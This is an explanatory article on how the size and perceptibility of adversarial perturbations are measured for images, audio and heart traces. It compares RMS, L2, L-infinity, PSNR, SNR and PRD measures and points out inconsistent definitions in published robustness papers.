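# Normalised root-mean-square distortion as a measure of how perceptible an adversarial change is

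## Adversarial changes and the question of whether they are noticed

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed the pixel values of photographs that a neural network had classified correctly, by amounts that are hard to see. In one figure, the network labels every altered photograph an ostrich. Attacks of this general kind are older. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and to theoretical work in 1988.

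Vassilev and colleagues require only that the modified sample make the model misclassify or misbehave, so the change can be any size. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt an equally broad definition and observe that much of the literature uses a narrower one, in which an adversarial example is a slightly perturbed copy of an input that the model handled correctly. Papers that use the narrower definition usually report the size of the change as a single number, and readers tend to take a small number to mean that nobody would notice the change.

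### One image as a list of numbers

A handwritten "1" from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits, has 28 rows and 28 columns of pixels. Each pixel has a value between 0 (blank paper) and 1 (full ink). A classifier receives the image as a list of n = 784 pixel values, x₁ to x₇₈₄. An attacker produces a second list, x′. The perturbation r is the difference between the two lists, rᵢ = x′ᵢ − xᵢ.

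Other inputs can also be written as lists of numbers. A sound recording is a series of air-pressure readings taken at regular intervals, and a heart trace or a received radio wave is a series of voltages. Such a series is called a time signal. A neural network also produces lists of its own, since each layer computes a new array of values from the array before it. The array that an inner layer computes is called a feature map. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, FC100-100-10, has two inner layers of 100 values each and ten outputs, one for each digit. Altering the "1" also alters those inner values, and the same subtraction gives their perturbation, although no person ever looks at them.

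The literature often uses three measures of the size of r. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference, ignoring sign. The root mean square, or RMS distortion, is the square root of the average squared difference.

$$\|r\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}\qquad \|r\|_\infty=\max_i |r_i|\qquad \mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}=\frac{\|r\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

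For the digit √n is 28, so the RMS distortion is the L2 distance divided by 28. Here are four changes to the "1", supposing that its stroke is 2 pixels wide and 20 tall:

| Change to the digit | L2 | L-infinity | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 0.058, up or down | 1.62 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Three pixels move by 0.94, the rest stay put | 1.63 | 0.94 | 0.058 |
| One pixel goes from blank to full ink | 1 | 1 | 0.036 |
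| The whole stroke moves one pixel sideways | 6.32 | 1 | 0.226 |

The top two rows have the same RMS distortion but would look nothing alike. One would show a faint mottling over the whole square, and the other three dark specks on clean paper. The last row, a one-pixel shift, has almost four times their distortion, yet most people would still call it the same "1" and might not notice the shift unless the two images alternated on a screen. Gilmer and colleagues use the one-pixel shift to make this point about the whole family of distances that includes L2 and L-infinity.

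Some papers confuse Euclidean distance with root-mean-square (RMS) distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call L2 the "standard Euclidean (root-mean-square) distance", but their formula does not divide by n. Szegedy and colleagues make the reverse mistake. In one experiment they enlarge their perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, but their formula scales the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.1. Taken literally, that would shrink the change to an RMS of about 0.004, so the description only makes sense if the double bars in the formula stand for the RMS. The two readings differ by a factor of 28 for an MNIST digit and nearly 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, before any division by another quantity, such as the strength of the original.

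### The distortion figures of 2013

Given an image x, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r with the smallest L2 length that would make a network give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error on the chosen label, and searched for the smallest weight on size that still produced that label.

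They then reported the distortion as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}{n}}$$

with n = 784 and pixel intensities scaled to the range from 0 to 1. This is the RMS distortion exactly as defined above. On MNIST they averaged it over the training images, for perturbations that brought a model's accuracy to 0%. The averages ran from 0.058 for FC100-100-10 to 0.14 for a linear classifier that they had deliberately regularised to an extreme degree, with four other models in between. For AlexNet, a much larger network trained on photographs, they give an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 randomly chosen examples. The caption with that figure does not repeat the formula or the scale. If both carry over, the change comes to about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

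These numbers are historical results, not thresholds. They are averages, so some images needed more distortion. They also depend on the search method, because a better search finds a closer adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner reported less total distortion than earlier attacks in every comparison they made on standard models. Above all, the numbers measure how far an image was from one the network misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues call the changes "visually hard to distinguish" and print examples, but the formula does not measure human perception.

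### Size and effect come apart

The same paper shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Szegedy and colleagues found that FC100-100-10 misclassified 100% of its own adversarial examples, which had an average distortion of 0.058. They then added random Gaussian noise to the same training images. The error was 0% at a standard deviation of 0.1, well above the adversarial size, and 5% at 0.3, about five times the adversarial size. Since the network made no errors on the clean training images, the whole difference in error rates comes from the direction of the change.

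The result does not depend on the network having memorised the images. A second experiment used test images and a network of the same design trained on half the data. This network misclassified 2% of the clean images, 2.6% of the images with noise of 0.1, and 100% of the images altered to fool it, which had an average distortion of 0.062.

The effect of a given distortion also depends on the model, so a distortion figure can't be linked to an effect unless the model is named. When the researchers tested the examples built against FC100-100-10 on other models, the distortion stayed at 0.058, but the error fell to 6.6% for a wider network of the same type and to 2% for a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). A linear classifier got 28.9% wrong, compared with 6.7% on clean images.

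Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offer a simple arithmetic explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A single unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every contribution increases the sum, which grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For the digit, with ε = 0.058, that is about 45 times m. If the signs are chosen at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected total is zero, and if the weights are of similar size, the typical size of the total is about ε·m·√n, or 1.6 times m. Both changes have the same L2, L-infinity and RMS, but the first typically moves the output about 28 times as far as the second.

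That factor of √n is fairly general. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves it for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear ones, showing that if the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply, a change in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial change to flip the label. For MNIST this predicts noise of around 28 × 0.058 = 1.6, more than the full range of a pixel. The constants in the theorem are loose for a single random direction, so the prediction is only good to an order of magnitude, but it roughly agrees with experiment. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to digits, people could hardly read them, but 51% were still classified correctly. Later theory and experiments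 in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) also support this pattern. In the setting studied there, the chance that a random perturbation causes an error shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

### Four questions for one number

Readers use a distortion figure to judge how large a change is, whether it alters the model's output, whether a person would notice it, and whether a sensor or an automatic check would detect it. The formula measures only size, and is one of several ways to summarise it, as the table shows. The noise experiments show that the formula does not measure the effect on the model's output.

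Whether people notice a change is also a separate question. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by making a large, plainly visible change that leaves the model's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the model's accuracy stayed at 100% while that of a second recogniser, standing in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. A small pilot with five people gave results consistent with the stand-in's. Gaussian noise of the same size spoiled the images faster than the crafted change did, so changes of equal size can differ in how much they damage recognisability.

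People can notice an adversarial change and still recognise what the image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues changed MNIST pixels by 0.25, which raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%, and remarked that people read such images without difficulty. But anyone who looks at a "1" on a field of grey mottling can see that the image has been altered. Many attackers only need the content to stay recognisable. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers will tolerate cropping and borders. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where the attacker had to produce an altered version that nobody could distinguish from the original, and in 2018 they found no compelling case.

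Pixel distances seem to have come to stand for invisibility largely by habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveys 32 papers, 27 of which used such distances in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed a good match with human perception without giving evidence. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric is a perfect measure of what people see as similar. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) rightly sets two separate requirements, that the change stay within a size limit and that humans not perceive it.

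Programs can detect changes that people cannot see. An 8-bit image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so a change to the "1" of less than half a step is lost to rounding when the file is saved. A change of one full step survives. Carlini and Wagner made a large photograph classifier err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. No viewer can see this change, but a program can find it by comparing the altered file with the original. Without the original, a program has to look for statistical traces. Gilmer and colleagues point out that these are easy to find if the attacker commits to a method first, but much harder to find if the attacker can tailor the change to the defender's model. Detection does not depend on the RMS distortion alone in either case.

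### Imperceptible to whom

Whether a change is imperceptible depends on the observer and the viewing conditions as well as on the change itself. Gilmer and colleagues note that the answer for the same pair of images can vary with how long the observer has to decide and whether they have any reason to look for differences. Screen size, viewing distance, lighting and the chance to compare with the original also matter.

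Two studies show how much usage can vary when authors set these conditions differently. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote which levels of change were "imperceivable". For changes limited by L-infinity distance, the level was 16/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses half that limit, 8/255, but does not claim that the change is invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority of images. These findings need not contradict each other, since the studies used different images, media and viewers, and a busy texture can hide a change that would be visible on a blank background.

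Observers also report changes that are not there. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a study, conducted in a single room with a 27-inch monitor, in which 7.4% of the ratings of unaltered images fell in the two grades for conspicuous perturbations. A claim that few people noticed an adversarial change should therefore be accompanied by the rate at which people reported changes in unaltered images.

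## Computing the distortion of one sample

Computing the distortion of one altered image takes only a few lines of code. The steps are to fix a scale for the values, align the image with the original, subtract one from the other, square the differences, average the squares, take the root and, if the figure has to be comparable across samples, divide by a normalising quantity. The arithmetic is easy, but the steps require harder choices, such as which scale and divisor to use. Two people who start from the same pair of images can report figures that differ by a factor of several hundred and both call them normalised RMS error.

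### From two images to one RMS

Image files hold values from 0 to 255. Many networks receive these values divided by 255, and some receive them rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A change of 8 steps at every value has an RMS distortion of 8 on the first scale, 0.0314 on the second and 0.0627 on the third, so a distortion figure needs a stated scale. The scale here runs from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise. Published conversions between scales can be wrong. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) correctly equates its own limit of 38 steps with 0.15, but converts another study's limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to roughly 25, 45 and 67 steps. Multiplying by 255 gives 25.5, 51 and 76.5.

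Next, the two images need to be aligned. Most comparison functions in *skimage.metrics*, part of the Python image-processing library scikit-image, require images of the same shape, but this does not catch every mismatch. Starting a crop one pixel further left or swapping the red and blue channels keeps the shape but adds differences that the attacker did not make. It is safest to compare the arrays at the stage where the attacker made the change, for example after resizing to the network's input size. Alignment should not undo the attack, though. If the attack consists only of shifting the image, the shift is the perturbation, and realigning the images will give a distortion of zero.

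Image libraries often store pixel values as unsigned 8-bit integers, which can't be negative, so subtracting one image from another can give wrong values. For example, 10 − 18 gives 248 instead of −8. Converting both arrays to floating-point numbers before subtracting avoids this.

The altered sample should be the one that the model receives, which may differ from the one that the attack's formula predicts. Suppose an attacker adds or subtracts 0.058 at random at each pixel of the "1". Its pixels are already at the ends of the scale, so clipping to the permitted range cancels about half of the changes, and the RMS falls from 0.058 to 0.041. Rounding can also change the distortion. In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) convert their adversarial images to whole values from 0 to 255, to imitate a realistic threat, and test one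 attack at strengths from 0.5 to 16. Whole values cannot record a change of 0.5, so the distortion at that setting differs from the nominal strength.

The average is over channel values, and a colour pixel has three of them. Summing the squared differences across all three channels but dividing by the number of pixels inflates the RMS by a factor of √3, so a uniform change of 0.0314 comes out as 0.0543.

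### What to divide by

Taking the average already divides by the number of values. Some authors mean only this by "normalised", and Szegedy and colleagues used a formula of this type. The division makes the result independent of image size. If two copies of a picture are placed side by side, the L2 distance grows by a factor of √2, while the RMS stays the same. The division does not adjust for the scale or the strength of the original, and it dilutes local changes. Three dark specks on a digit give a lower RMS if the digit sits on a larger blank page, although the specks are just as dark.

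Relative distortion divides by the length of the original. Both lengths contain the same factor √n, which cancels, so the ratio of lengths is also a ratio of RMS values:

$$\text{relative distortion}=\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|x\|_2}=\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(r)}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

Here RMS(r) is the RMS distortion and RMS(x) is the root mean square of the original's values. Multiplying both samples by the same constant does not change the ratio unless values clip, so it does not matter whether the scale runs to 1 or to 255. Brightening both samples until the highlights reach the maximum value removes the perturbation there, while the original's values stay high.

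Originals with a low RMS are a worse problem. For a night photograph with an RMS of 0.01, a change of 8/255 has a relative distortion of 3.1, and for an entirely black image the ratio is undefined. Programmers sometimes add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but the result for dark images then depends mainly on the constant.

Relative distortion also depends on where zero lies on the scale of pixel values. Adding the same amount to every value of both images changes the length of the original but does not change the perturbation. This happens whenever a program subtracts a dataset's average before passing images to a network. For example, if a photograph has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and every value is changed by 8/255, the relative distortion is 0.056. Subtracting the mean from both images raises it to 0.125.

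Dividing by the original's standard deviation solves this, because a constant offset has no effect on the spread of the values. The two divisors are related by

$$\mathrm{RMS}(x)^2=\mathrm{mean}(x)^2+\mathrm{sd}(x)^2$$

so the standard deviation is never larger than RMS(x), and dividing by it never gives a smaller result than relative distortion. The two agree when the mean is zero. The standard deviation fails on uniform originals, however bright they are: a photograph of a white wall has almost none.

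The fourth common divisor is the range, which can be either the possible range or the observed range. The possible range is set by the format (1 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 255 in a file). It is the same for every image, so it never gets close to zero, but it also doesn't reflect the strength of the original. The observed range is the difference between the largest and smallest values in a particular image. Dividing by it gives a distortion that stays the same when both the original and the altered image are shifted by the same offset or multiplied by the same factor. However, the observed range depends on just two values. In a dark photograph whose values run from 0 to 0.2, a single faulty pixel at 1 cuts the range-normalised distortion to a fifth. Clipping also limits the observed range, because once an image reaches both ends of the scale, its range stays at 1 however overexposed it gets.

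The "1" and its photographic negative show how much this matters. Both have 40 stroke pixels and 744 background pixels, and every pixel in each image changes by 0.058.

| RMS distortion divided by | Ink = 1, paper = 0 | Ink = 0, paper = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RMS of the original (relative distortion) | 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Standard deviation of the original | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Range | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Mean of the original | 1.14 | 0.061 |

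Inverting the digit reduces the relative distortion by a factor of more than four, and dividing by the mean, which some software offers, is far more erratic. For images, the plain RMS on a scale from 0 to 1 seems the safest choice because it is already divided by the range that the image format allows. The other divisors are more useful for data with no natural maximum.

Software packages differ in what they divide the RMS error by. According to the scikit-image documentation, the literature has no standard method of normalisation. The scikit-image function divides by the original's Euclidean length unless the user picks the range or the mean. The function described in Lightning AI's *Normalized Root Mean Squared Error (NRMSE)* divides by the mean by default. In the example given there, the original is 0, 1, 2, 2 and the altered version is 0, 1, 2, 3, so the RMS error is 0.5. Dividing by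 the mean gives 0.40, the range 0.25, the standard deviation 0.60, and an option called "l2" 0.17.

The relative distortion is 1/3, not that last value. The "l2" option divides the RMS, which already includes a division by √n, by the original's full L2 norm, so the result is too small by a factor of √n. That factor is 2 for four values and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. ReservoirPy, a library for a kind of recurrent network, offers the variance as a divisor. Variance is in squared units, so the result shrinks by a factor of 255 when the same data are rescaled from 0 to 1 to 0 to 255, which defeats the purpose of normalising.

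The order of the inputs can also matter. The scikit-image function takes the original first and the altered image second, while the Lightning function takes them in the opposite order. Swapping them in scikit-image means dividing by the length of the altered sample, which gives 0.27 instead of 0.33 for the four numbers above.

### Converting one measure into another

All the conversions follow from L2 = √n × RMS(r) and from the ratio above. Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels. The power of a signal is its mean square, and a ratio of powers in decibels is ten times its base-10 logarithm. Taking the square out of the logarithm turns the ten into a twenty:

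$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x)^2}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)^2}=-20\log_{10}\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the largest possible value M in place of the original's own strength:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{M}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)}\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}-\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{M}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

On a scale that starts at zero, PSNR is therefore the range-normalised distortion in decibels, with the sign reversed so that a larger number means a smaller change. Halving the distortion adds 6 dB to both PSNR and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The difference between them depends only on the original image, and PSNR is never lower than SNR because the image's root-mean-square value cannot exceed the scale's maximum.

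Here is a change of 8/255 at every value, with no clipping, in two common sizes of colour image:

| | 3 × 224 × 224 | 3 × 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values, n | 150,528 | 3,072 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.0314 | 0.0314 |
| RMS distortion | 0.0314 | 0.0314 |
| L2 distance | 12.2 | 1.74 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |

Relative distortion and SNR are missing because they depend on the image's own RMS. If that is 0.5, the relative distortion is 0.063 and the SNR is 24.0 dB. For a darker image with an RMS of 0.1, they are 0.31 and 10.1 dB. Image size doesn't affect either measure, but it greatly affects the L2 distance. An L2 distance of 12.2 in the smaller format would mean an RMS distortion of 0.22, seven times that in the larger format.

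An L-infinity distance converts exactly to an RMS only if every value changes by the same amount, as it does here. Otherwise, the RMS is at most the L-infinity distance and at least that distance divided by √n, which it equals when only one value has changed. Ozbulak and colleagues set a limit of 38 steps, so none of their images had an RMS above 0.149 or a PSNR below 16.5 dB. Most could have had much less distortion than that.

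The value of M in PSNR is easy to get wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest value is 1 but the full range is 2, so the same change of 8 steps has a PSNR of 24.0 dB if M is 1 and 30.1 dB if M is 2. The scikit-image function uses the full range, and estimates it from the data type if the user does not supply it. For SSIM, a comparison score built from local statistics, the developers warn that this estimate is 2 for floating-point images, when most people want 1. The same mistake in PSNR would raise every result by 6 dB, making each change look smaller than it is.

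### Relative distortion in the image papers

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) was an early and influential use of relative distortion to grade classifiers. For each test image, its algorithm searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The paper defines the classifier's robustness as the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, averaged over the test set. The search is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation, so the computed figure is an upper bound on the true value.

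Their averages run from 0.20 (an SNR of 14 dB) for LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST digits, down to 0.0019 (54 dB) for GoogLeNet, a large one trained on ImageNet photographs. How much more change the digit classifier appears to withstand depends on the measure. The normalised distortions differ by a factor of about 100. If the digit has the same RMS as the "1", 0.226, and the photograph has an RMS of 0.5, the same two perturbations have RMS distortions of 0.045 and 0.00095, which differ by a factor of about 48. Their L2 distances are 1.26 and 0.37, which differ by a factor of just over three. The photograph's RMS distortion is a quarter of one step in an 8-bit file, so rounding would probably remove much of the change.

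The distortion depends on the attack as much as on the divisor. On the same digit classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a relative distortion of 0.25 for the search method of Szegedy and colleagues and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel by the same amount. They set that amount to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images. A relative distortion of 1.0 is an SNR of 0 dB, so the perturbation was as strong as the digits.

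Two years later, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) used the same ratio to measure attack strength in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, calling it the "normalized L2-dissimilarity". They tested whether operations such as JPEG compression could remove a perturbation before the image reached the classifier, and plotted accuracy against the dissimilarity for four attacks. The formula is the one in *DeepFool*, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to the smallest change that worked on each image, while Guo and colleagues adjusted each attack to reach a chosen level. Their value therefore does not show how small a change would have been enough. Folz and colleagues adopted the measure to compare their own defence, and averaged it only over images that the classifier had classified correctly.

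Guo and colleagues also summarise their attacks as ones that "perturb pixel values by 8% on average". The formula does not compute the average percentage change in pixel values, though readers could easily take the phrase that way. In an image where half the values are 0.9 and half are 0.1, a uniform change of 0.051 gives a relative distortion of 0.08. The bright values change by about 6% and the dark ones by 51%, so the average percentage change is 28%. For pixels at zero, the percentage change is undefined.

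The same paper also pairs ε = 0.03 with a dissimilarity of 0.075 in one illustration. The attack is iterative, and ε in its formula is the size of one step. The attack takes ten steps in the main experiments, and these can add up or partly cancel, so the total change at a value could be anything up to 0.3. Dividing ε by the dissimilarity is therefore not a valid way to find the image's RMS, even though the result, 0.4, is plausible. The dissimilarity is more reliable than ε here because it comes from the finished image.

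### Definitions that don't match the numbers

Sometimes the formula or its description is wrong, and the reader has to work out from the results what was computed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports L2 distance as "total root-mean-square distortion normalized by the total number of pixels". This could mean the ordinary RMS, which divides by n under the root. It could also mean the L2 distance divided by n, or an RMS divided by n a second time.

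An appendix on MNIST gives one mean distortion in two forms, 1.45 "un-normalized" and 0.0019 "per-pixel normalized". Dividing 1.45 by 784, the number of pixels, gives 0.00185, while dividing it by 28, the square root of that number, gives 0.052. The normalised MNIST figure is therefore the L2 distance divided by n rather than by √n. The paper's strongest attack on Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each image with the closest one that a generator can produce, used a maximum distortion of 0.0051 in the same units. That is an L2 distance of 4.0 and an RMS of 0.14, or 36 steps in an 8-bit file. Someone who took 0.0051 for an RMS would think that the change was about one step.

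Athalye and colleagues list this result as 0.005 in their summary table, and they give the same figure for the attack on the defences of Guo and colleagues, which used ImageNet photographs. Reading the ImageNet figure the same way as the MNIST one, as a Euclidean distance divided by n, would imply an RMS of about 1.9 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but the largest possible value is 1. If n counts pixels instead of colour values, the RMS would be 0.65, which would severely distort the picture. The ImageNet figure only makes sense as an ordinary RMS, so the two equal entries apparently represent changes whose RMS values differ by a factor of 28.

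The main text also gives inconsistent figures for the ImageNet attack. It reports an RMS of 0.05 and a normalised dissimilarity, as defined by Guo and colleagues, of 0.01. Dividing the first by the second gives the RMS of the original image, which would be 5 on a scale that stops at 1. With the table's figure of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the original's RMS is 0.5, an ordinary value for a photograph, so the figure in the text is most likely missing a zero. These discrepancies don't affect whether the attacks worked, but they do matter to anyone who quotes the sizes of the distortions.

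Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, define distortion as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2$$

which is the mean square without the root. On MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, their averages for four networks lie between 0.084 and 0.098. Taken at face value, these correspond to RMS distortions of 0.29 to 0.31, stronger than the "1" itself. But Gu and Rigazio followed the procedure of Szegedy and colleagues with only a small modification, and one of their networks has the same layers as FC100-100-10, for which Szegedy and colleagues found an RMS of 0.058. Their own figure for it is 0.084. As an RMS that is about one and a half times the earlier result, and as a mean square it is five times. They probably left the root out of the formula and not out of the calculation, though the numbers alone cannot prove it.

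The missing root also changes the size of Gu and Rigazio's main result. They trained that network with a penalty meant to make it less sensitive to small changes, and the average distortion needed to fool it rose from 0.084 to 0.107. Attackers therefore had to make changes 27% larger if those figures are RMS values, but only 13% larger if they are mean squares.

### What a reader needs in order to recompute a figure

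Ozbulak and colleagues come close to a good model for reporting distortion. Their supplement gives the formulas for L2 and L-infinity distance, states that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, gives the number of values as 3 × 224 × 224, and confirms that the altered images contain only whole 8-bit steps. Readers can use these details to convert the L2 results to RMS distortion. For example, the average L2 distance differed by as much as 1.01 depending on which 1,000 source images were drawn. Dividing by 388, the square root of the number of values, gives an RMS difference of 0.0026, or two thirds of a step.

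To let readers recompute the distortion of one sample under any of the definitions above, authors would need to give:

- the formula, with the root and the division by n in their proper places
- the scale of the values, and the M behind any PSNR
- n, as channels times height times width, so that nobody confuses pixels with values
- the mean and RMS of the original, from which the standard deviation follows, and its smallest and largest values if the divisor is the observed range
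- the stage at which they compared the two samples: before or after resizing, subtraction of a mean, clipping and rounding
- for an iterative attack, whether ε is the size of one step or a limit on the whole change

Publishing the original and the altered array, in the form that the model received them, answers nearly all of these at once.

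## Measuring changes to sound, radio, medical and other time signals

The formulas for images also work on time signals, but the results are easier to misread. An image file has a fixed zero and maximum, and most image classifiers take inputs of a fixed size. In a recording from a microphone, electrode or antenna, the zero may depend on the equipment, the signal's strength can vary a hundredfold within a second, and the number of values depends on how the recording is cut.

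### Constant offsets

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's voltage. Suppose a recorder stores the trace as whole numbers from 0 to 2,047, with 1,024 standing for zero volts. The trace averages zero volts and has a standard deviation of 60 units. An attacker adds a change with an RMS of 6 units.

| | RMS of the original | Relative distortion | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | 1,026 | 0.6% | 44.7 dB |
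| After subtracting 1,024 from both traces | 60 | 10% | 20.0 dB |

Both rows describe the same heartbeat and the same attack, but the offset makes the change look 17 times smaller.

The attacker's change can also include an offset. Raising every value by 6 units gives an RMS distortion of 6 without changing the trace's shape. Subtracting the original's mean from both traces keeps this offset in the measured distortion, while subtracting each trace's own mean removes it. The right choice depends on how much the signal's level matters, which is usually little in an ECG and a great deal in a blood-pressure reading.

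*Preventing Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) alters smart meter readings so that software cannot work out which appliances a household is using. The method limits the largest single change and requires the changes within a window to add up to zero, which keeps the bill correct. This rules out a constant offset but still allows a rise in the first half of the window and an equal drop in the second, which would appear on a plot as a step.

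### Sound: quiet passages and decibels

For example, a ten-second recording might contain nine seconds of speech at an RMS of 0.1 and a one-second pause of only room noise at an RMS of 0.001. One attacker adds a hiss with an RMS of 0.01 during the pause. Another spreads the same energy evenly over all ten seconds.

| | Hiss in the pause only | Hiss throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SNR of the whole clip | 29.5 dB | 29.5 dB |
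| Average of the ten one-second SNRs | 30.5 dB | 26.0 dB |
| Lowest one-second SNR | −20 dB | −10 dB |

During the pause, the first hiss is ten times as strong as the room noise, and a listener with headphones would probably hear it, even though the whole-clip SNR of 29.5 dB looks good.

The middle row is the segmental SNR. It splits the clip into K segments, computes each segment's SNR in decibels, and averages the results:

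$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{seg}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in k}x_i^2}{\sum_{i\in k}r_i^2}$$

An unaltered segment has an infinite SNR, and an altered segment of pure digital silence has an SNR of minus infinity, so programs usually cap the values (here at −10 and 35 dB) before averaging. Segmental SNR is meant to expose damage to quiet passages, but in this example it gives the hiss in the pause the better score, because nine unaltered seconds outweigh one altered second in the average. Reporting the lowest segment's SNR and the segment length as well would avoid this. *Dompteur* (2021) presents a speech recogniser designed to force attackers into the range that people can hear. The paper uses segmental SNR to approximate perceived quality, but describes the approximation as rough and adds a listening test.

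Clip length matters for the same reason. Adding another 90 seconds of speech to the first clip would raise its whole-clip SNR to 40 dB, with the hiss as loud as before. Some attacks are short by design; *GhostWord* (2026), for example, changes only one word. If that word takes up a twentieth of a recording and is as loud as the rest, the SNR of the whole recording is 13 dB higher than the SNR of the word.

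Many papers on sound report the loudness of the change relative to the original, which is the SNR with the sign reversed. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{dB}(x_1)=10\log\frac{S(x_1)}{S(x)}$$

where S is the intensity of a sound and x the original. The paper calls x₁ the adversarial audio, which would normally mean the original plus the change. If the change has a tenth of the original's RMS and is unrelated to it, that reading gives about +0.04 dB. Putting the change alone into the formula gives −20 dB. The paper describes its distortions as quieter than the original and therefore negative, so x₁ is almost certainly the change.

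Other papers limit the peak change. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognisers, describes a peak change of 500 as fairly perceptible. It mentions earlier attacks that used limits of 400 and 100 to keep the change hard to hear. If these are steps of ordinary 16-bit audio, which runs from −32,768 to 32,767, 500 is about 1.5% of the maximum. A limit of 400 is only 1.9 dB below the level *WaveGuard* calls fairly perceptible.

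### Heart traces: percentage root-mean-square difference

Engineers who compress ECGs measure the damage with the percentage root-mean-square difference, or PRD. It comes in two versions, and papers do not always say which they use:

$$\mathrm{PRD}=100\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(x'_i-x_i)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}}\qquad \mathrm{PRD}_{\text{mean removed}}=100\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(x'_i-x_i)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

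The first is the relative distortion as a percentage. The second divides by the original's standard deviation instead. For the stored trace above, they give 0.6% and 10%.

Removing the mean doesn't remove slow drift. Breathing and loose electrodes make the baseline of an ECG wander, which increases the standard deviation. If drift with an RMS of 120 units is added to the heartbeat's 60 units, the mean-removed PRD falls from 10% to 4.5%, so a poor recording makes an attack look gentler. Filtering out the drift before computing the divisor solves this, provided the authors describe the filter.

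PRD also weights each part of the heartbeat by its energy, which has little to do with its importance for diagnosis. A simplified one-second heartbeat might have three smooth bumps: a P wave 0.1 millivolts high lasting 0.1 seconds, a main spike of 1 millivolt lasting 0.1 seconds, and a T wave of 0.3 millivolts lasting 0.2 seconds. Erasing the P wave gives a PRD of 9.2%, or 10.2% with the mean removed. Faint noise with an RMS of 0.022 millivolts over the whole second gives the same figures. The noise would leave the trace readable, but a missing P wave is one of the signs doctors use to recognise atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

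### Radio signals

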